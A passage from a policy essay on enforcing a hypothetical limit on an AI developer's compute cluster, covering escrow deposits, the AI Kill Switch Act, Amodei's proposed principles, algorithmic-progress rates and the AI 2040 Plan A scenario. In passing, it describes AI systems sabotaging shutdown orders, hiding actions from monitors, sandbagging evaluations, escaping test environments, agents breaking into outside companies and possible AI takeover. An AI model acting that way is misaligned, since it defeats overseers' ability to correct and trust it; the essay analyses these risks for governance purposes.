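and at 50% the penalty only has to exceed $980 million. Deletion is never complete, though, because the researchers will remember which experiments worked.

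The rent probably understates what the breach is worth. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) gives Anthropic's value at its stock market listing as about $1.5 trillion. If a month of secret training raised the value of a company that size by 1%, the gain would be $15 billion and the fine would need to be $30 billion, which few developers could pay from cash. Fines that large need to be backed by penalties for individuals. Knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is already a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, so a law could require an executive to certify to an agency every month that North was off.

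No court can fine a great power, so a treaty relies on the threat that the other side will restart its own clusters. The threat works only for limits whose violation the other side can detect. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* cites the 1963 test ban, which covered nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left out underground tests because other countries couldn't reliably detect them. The article also describes a model of a two-player race in which the country that is behind sprints while the leader pauses. The country that is behind stops sprinting if it sees catastrophe as worse, but not if it has fewer chips. It would therefore be hard to hold a treaty partner to a limit if it doesn't believe in the danger, whatever the penalty for breaking it.

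### Deposits, automatic penalties and chip supply

A deposit that the developer can lose deters more than a fine that arrives after years of litigation. The developer could place $2 billion with an independent escrow agent when it signs and get the money back after 12 months if it has complied. At a 5% cost of capital, the deposit would cost $100 million, about 1% of what the developer already loses by idling North.

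Better monitoring allows a smaller deposit. If inspectors come only every three months, the developer could gain $2.9 billion between visits, and the deposit should be about twice that. With a live meter on North, outsiders would notice a violation within hours, and even a week's use is worth only about $230 million.

The live meter also makes automatic penalties possible. The escrow agent could pay out $65 million, twice a day's rent, for every day North's computers drew more than an agreed amount of power. The developer would have a few days to show that the meter was faulty, but otherwise nobody would need to argue about intentions. South's sensors would raise too many false alarms for automatic penalties, so a panel would have to examine the evidence first.

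American contract law limits the penalties that private parties can set for breaking a commitment. Courts refuse to enforce an agreed sum far above the likely loss, because they regard it as a private punishment. But when detection is uncertain, the sum must exceed the gain from cheating to deter it, so a sum large enough to deter may be too large to enforce. Courts allow more latitude when losses are hard to measure, as they would be for a rival that kept its own cluster idle in good faith. A statute avoids the problem because it can openly set punitive amounts.

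The money should go to safety research or to the fund that rewards whistleblowers. If it went to the other signatories, they would gain from falsely accusing the developer.

Losing access to new chips could hurt a developer more than a fine. If the hypothetical developer's capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, a three-month halt in deliveries leaves it about 270,000 H100-equivalents short of its plan. At the Memphis rent, that shortfall costs about $660 million a month. A chipmaker could write such a halt into its sales contracts, but it would be punishing one of its best customers. If several suppliers agreed to cut off the same developer, that would be a group boycott, which might break antitrust law. A government order would solve both problems. The November rule on rented chips already works in a similar way for Chinese companies abroad, but Congress would probably have to pass a law before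 officials could stop deliveries to an American developer at home.

### The AI Kill Switch Act and other shutdown powers

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into outside companies, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The secretary of homeland security could order developers to use that ability after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

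According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the bill covers systems that would cost more than $100 million to develop at ordinary cloud prices, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. The secretary could act if, for example, a system sabotaged an order to shut down, hid its actions from monitors, or unintentionally caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Orders would have to be proportionate, so the company might first have to limit access to the system or cut its computing power, and would have to shut it down only if milder steps weren't enough. Officials could check compliance through audits and on-site inspections, but would get no control over the company's servers.

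The company could ask the secretary within 48 hours to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. It could then go to the federal appeals court in Washington. This is the fastest procedure in any of the American proposals described here, and it makes the company, rather than the government, wait during a dispute.

The bill leaves two gaps in enforcing a limit on clusters. Every trigger concerns what a model does, so secretly training a well-behaved model on North wouldn't activate any of them. The company must also be offering the system to outside users, which seems to exclude a model that exists only inside the company. Congress could close both gaps by making a breach of a registered cluster limit a separate trigger.

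The fines are also low for a company of this size. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day, while North earns the equivalent of $23 million to $33 million a day in rent. A developer that openly defied the government would still earn more than it paid in fines until a court intervened. The ordinary fine of up to $2 million a day is less than a tenth of the rent.

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, considers it "very unlikely" that officials could use such a law to stop a cyber intrusion immediately. He also fears that companies would do no more than meet the government's minimum standard. The first objection is strong for a model that attacks computers within minutes, but weaker for a cluster, since useful training on North takes weeks.

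Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would allow emergency restrictions when a catastrophe is imminent, with review inside the agency and limited review by courts, according to amuse in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. The bill would also require the largest developers to hire verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department for regular checks.

### Amodei's five principles

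Amodei's outline for a federal law, published on 30 November, goes further than either bill in controlling development inside the company. As Hot Air summarises them, his five principles are:

1. Developers assess the risks of a new frontier model before they train it or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. The government, or testers it licenses, examines models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Officials may block training or use if the risk is unacceptable.
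3. Every frontier company admits evaluators with access like an employee's.
4. A much stronger model may not help develop later ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency may extend the wait.
5. An agency sets thresholds of capability with matching safety requirements, and blocks models that pass a threshold without meeting them.

Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the fourth principle to itself, with an exemption for safety work. Amodei argues for a law because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", as he wrote in a September essay quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. He also wants states to remain free to go further in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance with the law to shield companies from lawsuits over harm.

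The fifth principle is an alternative to limiting clusters, and Amodei prefers it to compute caps. He has conceded that companies might game limits on inputs such as compute. Like other checkpoints, it would cost a developer with good safeguards much less than idling North, but it would depend on tests that models often recognise as tests. It could be combined with limits on clusters, since an agency that blocks a training run must be able to confirm that the cluster isn't continuing it.

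Zvi supports mandatory risk assessments and audits but asks how they would be enforced. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework for California's law while keeping its own separate one, and he expects less willing companies to treat the reports as a formality. Penalties scaled to the gain from a violation would solve part of this problem. They work best for rules with a measurable breach, and it is far easier to establish whether North is running than whether a risk report is honest.

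Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours counts at least 250 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the Senate, so at least 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives would have to join them. He sees signs that kill switches might get that much support, but he doesn't yet see such signs for rules strong enough to slow development.

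### Regulatory capture and selective enforcement

*AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry's leaders shape to keep out competitors. Sacks argues that audits and assessments are fixed costs that a large company with one family of models can absorb but small companies with custom models can't. Townhall cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency that once regulated American airlines and approved no new major carrier in 40 years.

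The charge has some merit against the draft bill attributed to Anthropic. A response to Amodei, reprinted by Hot Air, puts today's frontier models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the draft's threshold. The natural solution is a higher threshold. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, would require licensed verifiers only for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.

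Limits on clusters are less open to the charge of protecting the leading companies, because they cost more for companies with larger clusters. Idling the North cluster costs $8–12 billion a year, while a start-up without such a cluster pays nothing. A compute cap can still protect the leaders if it freezes each company's compute at its present level, because no company could then overtake another. A single ceiling for all companies would let smaller ones catch up.

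Critics also object that the prospective auditors have ties to Anthropic. The American Conservative reports that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, and that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years. These ties strengthen the case for letting the other signatories appoint and pay the auditor, but they aren't a reason to leave the developers unaudited.

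The other worry is that officials would use their powers against companies they dislike. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, complains in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but never mentions controlling the officials who could switch it off. Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress share some of this concern. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they want to avoid any new regulator that is likely to be misused, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies.

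Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* describes the danger as already real, citing the administration's recent treatment of Anthropic. It proposes that the law name one responsible agency and define the trigger in objective terms, such as the Anthropic draft's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It would also require the government to prove its case before a judge even in an emergency, when a faster procedure would apply.

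These safeguards take time, which is a serious drawback when a model is already out of control. The delay is much less of a problem for a cluster limit. The trigger can be a meter reading that both sides receive, which leaves officials little room to pick a target. If a judge ruled within a week of the first unexplained reading, North might not have finished restarting, and the developer would have gained almost nothing.

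## Adjusting and lifting the limit

A developer can keep North switched off all year and still build stronger models each month, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. They call this algorithmic progress, although better training data also contributes. A fixed limit therefore weakens over time, so an agreement needs rules for tightening and eventually lifting it.

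### How fast the compute requirement falls

The usual figure is a threefold fall each year, but recent estimates range from less than twofold to sixtyfold. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, guessed tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. He added that he might have given a different answer on another day.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate. It tracks the models that reached each level of ability with the least training compute. The average trend is sixtyfold a year, and the median is sixteenfold. Ho warns that this method fits lines to a few models and can produce absurd results, such as 30,000-fold a year.

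Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment with a much lower result. The researchers trained small models using different combinations of training recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Over that period, better data cut the compute needed twelvefold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. When the two were measured together, the improvement was 1.57-fold a year.

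Some of the agreement on roughly threefold a year is coincidental. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates with halving times of six to eight months, but one measures the compute needed for training and another measures the price of running open models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combined both kinds of estimate, with most weight on running costs, and got about 2.5-fold a year.

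### How much of the progress depends on scale

All these rates would mislead anyone setting a cap if new methods worked better only because developers kept using more compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found a fivefold yearly gain using one family of Llama models. It assumed that the gain was the same at every scale because there was too little data to test this.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested it on small models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). An earlier study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. At small scales, Gundlach's team could account for a gain of less than 100 times. Most of the remaining gain seems to come from two changes whose benefits grow with compute. Developers replaced an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which nearly all language models now use,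 and they found a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The team projects that, at 2023 levels of compute, these two changes account for 88% of the gains it could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that between 2017 and 2025, algorithmic efficiency rose about 21,400-fold (about 3.5-fold a year) for developers whose compute was growing, but only 155-fold (1.9-fold a year) for runs held at 10^18 FLOP. Nearly all of the smaller gain came from the transformer. On these figures, a hard cap on training runs would last longer than MIRI's drafters assumed, and they would have less reason to ban research into efficiency. A cap might also slow the search for better methods, because the best ones can look unimpressive in small experiments.

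The evidence for this is thin. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Ho points out that the projections extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the compute the team used. The experiments also left out reinforcement learning. Ho notes that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily. Researchers under a long cap would also probably change what they look for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that they might develop methods for making better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Threefold a year is still a reasonable planning figure, but it is too uncertain to write into a ten-year treaty as a constant.

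Automated research could also speed up the rate itself. Tadepalli models a developer with fixed compute and fixed staff whose AI systems do a growing share of the research. Progress keeps accelerating only if two conditions hold: AI must take over the remaining human tasks fast enough, and each doubling of total research effort must at least double the work AI gets out of a chip. The second condition depends on the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research effort, both in logarithmic units per year:

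0.92 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.07.

A value above 1 is enough, but the 95% range is 0.45 to 2.52. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations, though Tadepalli says this is not the probability of such an explosion. The model also leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, which is much of what a developer loses by idling North. The model therefore probably overstates the danger under a limit on clusters.

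### Holding the invented developer still

Under the pledge, the developer has 200,000 H100-equivalents for research. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, then after t years the same ability takes only

200,000 ÷ 3^t H100-equivalents.

The developer would have to give up almost 9% of its research chips each month, about 17,500 in the first month, to keep the best model it could train from scratch at the same level. After a year, it would have 67,000 left. The table shows how much this depends on the rate. The last column gives the time until 200,000 chips can do what 500,000 could on the day the pledge began.

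| Yearly fall in compute needed | Research chips allowed after one year | After two years | Time until better methods cancel the original cut |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.57-fold (small runs, data and recipes) | 127,000 | 81,000 | 24 months |
| 1.9-fold (runs held at 10^18 FLOP) | 105,000 | 55,000 | 17 months |
| 3-fold | 67,000 | 22,000 | 10 months |
| 10-fold | 20,000 | 2,000 | 5 months |
| 60-fold | 3,300 | 56 | 3 months |

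So at threefold a year, a 12-month pledge holds the developer below its starting point for only the first ten months. After that, the developer is still behind where it would have been without the pledge, because it would have had more chips as well as the better methods.

AI capabilities could still improve under a shrinking allowance. A developer could keep training its best existing model instead of starting again, or let each training run last longer. But a limit on the whole field would also slow the search for better methods, so the allowance could shrink more slowly.

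Scher and Thiergart point out that auditors also have to watch smaller and smaller clusters as methods improve. *The Closing Window* classes such improvements as almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can make researchers forget a method.

### When to review the limit, and who decides

Ending the limit on a fixed date is the simplest rule, because nobody has to judge when to lift it. But a developer could plan around the date by preparing data and code for a large run and having new chips delivered the day after the limit ends. The agreement must also specify what happens if the parties can't agree at a review. If the limit lapses, a party that wants it gone only has to stall, but if it continues until everyone agrees to end it, one party can keep it in force forever. Lapsing is tolerable for a one-year pledge, but a treaty would do better with a short automatic extension while the governments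 negotiate.

The AI Futures Project would adjust limits based on measured capability, using, for example, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points, or four months, which implies that leading models were gaining about two points a month. An agreement could require further cuts to the hypothetical developer's research chips whenever its best model, released or not, gained more than three points in a quarter, about half the pace of those leading models.

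The developer could respond by making its models underperform on the tests, which researchers call sandbagging. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by training a model further on research tasks, to bring out hidden ability, and by having AI systems search the company's work for signs that it trained models to underperform. Some of the tests should also be private. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, so an average across many subjects could rise slowly while a model's research skills improved quickly. An outside body should therefore choose the tests and give research skills extra weight.

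Incidents, such as a model breaking out of a test environment, could also trigger a review. But this gives the developer a reason to report fewer incidents, or to call them routine faults. Waiting for an incident may also be too late, since the first serious failure could be irreversible. The auditor should be able to tighten the limit immediately after an incident, with a panel reviewing the decision within days, but a narrower response is often better. If a company catches a model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor, withdrawing that model matters more than idling another 50,000 chips.

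Completed safety work is the condition closest to the purpose of a limit. The AI Futures Project proposes that several outside assessors estimate each company's risk of causing a catastrophe over a coming period. The company would have to keep the weighted average of these estimates below a ceiling. The project's illustrative ceiling is about 1% a month, which it admits is enormously high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

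Unlike a fixed limit on chips, this rule rewards a company for making its models safer. But companies would press the assessors to find their models safe, and might reduce immediate risks while neglecting slower research. Passing tests might also be weak evidence that a model is safe. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project explains in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that a misaligned model could recognise its situation and hide the problem until hiding it no longer mattered.

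*The Closing Window* recommends acting early because there may be no reliable warning before it is too late. The invented pledge could reflect this by making the limit easier to tighten than to loosen. The number of research chips would fall on a schedule, which the auditor could speed up. Only a panel chosen by the other signatories could slow the schedule or release North early, and it would have to publish its reasons first.

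### The overhang objection

A common objection is that a limit only postpones progress, because idle chips accumulate and the developer can use them all at once when the limit ends. This stock of idle chips is called a compute overhang.

The invented developer would have a large one if it kept taking deliveries, because after a year it would have 1,600,000 new H100-equivalents as well as North. Once customers got back the 500,000 they had before, research could jump from 200,000 to 2,100,000. That is 3.4 doublings, or about 11 months of progress at 3.25 months per doubling, and it could arrive within a few training runs. The developer would only be catching up to where it would have been without the pledge, but it could do so too fast for anyone to test each model before the next one arrived.

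Chips that can run models but not train them also add to the overhang. In Tadepalli's analysis, these chips determine how many automated researchers can work at once. A developer that trained a good automated researcher after the limit ended could immediately run it on all of them, unless the chips' makers had built particular models into the circuits.

Releasing the machines in stages would slow the jump. If research compute could grow no more than fourfold a year after the pledge, the developer would need 20 months to bring all the machines back, which is longer than the pledge lasts. During that time it would be paying for idle chips and would be increasingly tempted to cheat.

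A cap on new chips works better. If the developer adds none, lifting the limit only returns research from 200,000 chips to 500,000. That increase is worth 4.3 months of progress, and a staged release takes eight months. But if the cap applies to only one company, the chips it would have bought still exist. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, so the developer could buy or rent a great deal of it as soon as its cap ended. Only a limit on all large buyers, or on chip production, would prevent this.

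The other reply is that the same jump is less dangerous if developers have used the time well. In one AI Futures Project illustration, AI has a 75% chance of permanently taking control if developers race at full speed, and about a 40% chance under a regime based on risk assessments. These figures are the project's guesses and assume competent assessors. Kokotajlo expects that making highly capable AI safe will probably take more than a year, so a single 12-month pledge would provide only part of the time needed.

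The overhang is therefore a good argument against limits that let chips pile up for years, but a weak one against a one-year limit with a cap. Kokotajlo fears that if a long agreement failed, countries would resume racing with 10 or even 100 times as much compute as when they stopped.

### Plan A: destroying the new chips

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) summarises *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In the scenario, the United States and China locate an estimated 98.5% of existing AI chips and put them in data centres that both can inspect. New chips may go only to such sites. The two governments then jointly raise a shared ceiling on AI capability, pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts, and continue to superintelligence around 2040. The pause can continue if the safety problems are still unsolved by then.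 The plan is meant to finish within about a decade, partly because a secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips might catch up after that.

Meanwhile, the number of chips keeps growing. To deal with the overhang, the project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", modelled on nuclear deterrence. Each country would hold a switch that could destroy the chips its rival had added since the deal. Alternatively, each would build its new data centres in a country where the rival could destroy them without killing anyone or starting a world war. The scenario puts American sites in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal collapsed, both sides would be left with roughly the hardware they had at the start. Each would know in advance that breaking the deal would gain it no extra compute.

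For the invented developer, this would mean destroying the 1,600,000 new H100-equivalents and keeping the original million. Researchers would still have the methods they had discovered in the meantime. If methods improve threefold a year, after ten years each chip could do as much training as 59,000 chips using the old methods, so the countries would still be far from their starting point. If most gains depend on scale, the new methods would help much less on the old hardware. But then Forethought's other objection applies: Plan A lets the largest training runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035 while trying to hold back better algorithms, and more compute makes those algorithms easier to find.

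*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan specifies how to destroy chips but not how to settle a disagreement before it comes to that. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that keep learning while in use. American regulators want to ban this and Chinese ones don't, so the two presidents bargain and threaten until China gives in. The essay contrasts this with the World Trade Organization, whose members agreed on a procedure for disputes. A government would want to know how disputes would be settled before giving its rival the power to wreck much of its economy.

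The essay also argues that the threat would probably not work the way nuclear deterrence does. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, but no equally clear sign would show that a country has begun a dangerous AI project, and experts would probably disagree about whether it had. A government might also destroy chips for an unrelated reason. For instance, if China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China could gain from destroying both sides' chips. In a reply, the AI Futures Project says that it would welcome a better decision procedure, and that research transparency plus the threat of destruction would still improve on today's situation.

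Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that making data centres easy to destroy need not bring stability. Nuclear deterrence relies on weapons that can survive a first strike and hit back, whereas these data centres would be valuable targets. In a crisis or after a false alarm, each side might seize or sabotage the other's before losing its own. Canada and Mongolia would also have their own views on the arrangement. Friedman cites the project's own estimate of a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years, so the destruction mechanism would have a good chance of being tested.

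These criticisms are strong, and the plan needs the mechanism only because it lets the number of chips grow. Limiting chip production would give up more economic growth but leave far less to destroy if the agreement failed. Friedman would start with narrower obligations, outside arbitration and a notice period for withdrawal. The invented pledge could adopt the notice period now. If the developer had to give 90 days' notice and keep North off during that time, its rivals would have almost six months' warning before North could restart and finish a run of 10^27 FLOP.
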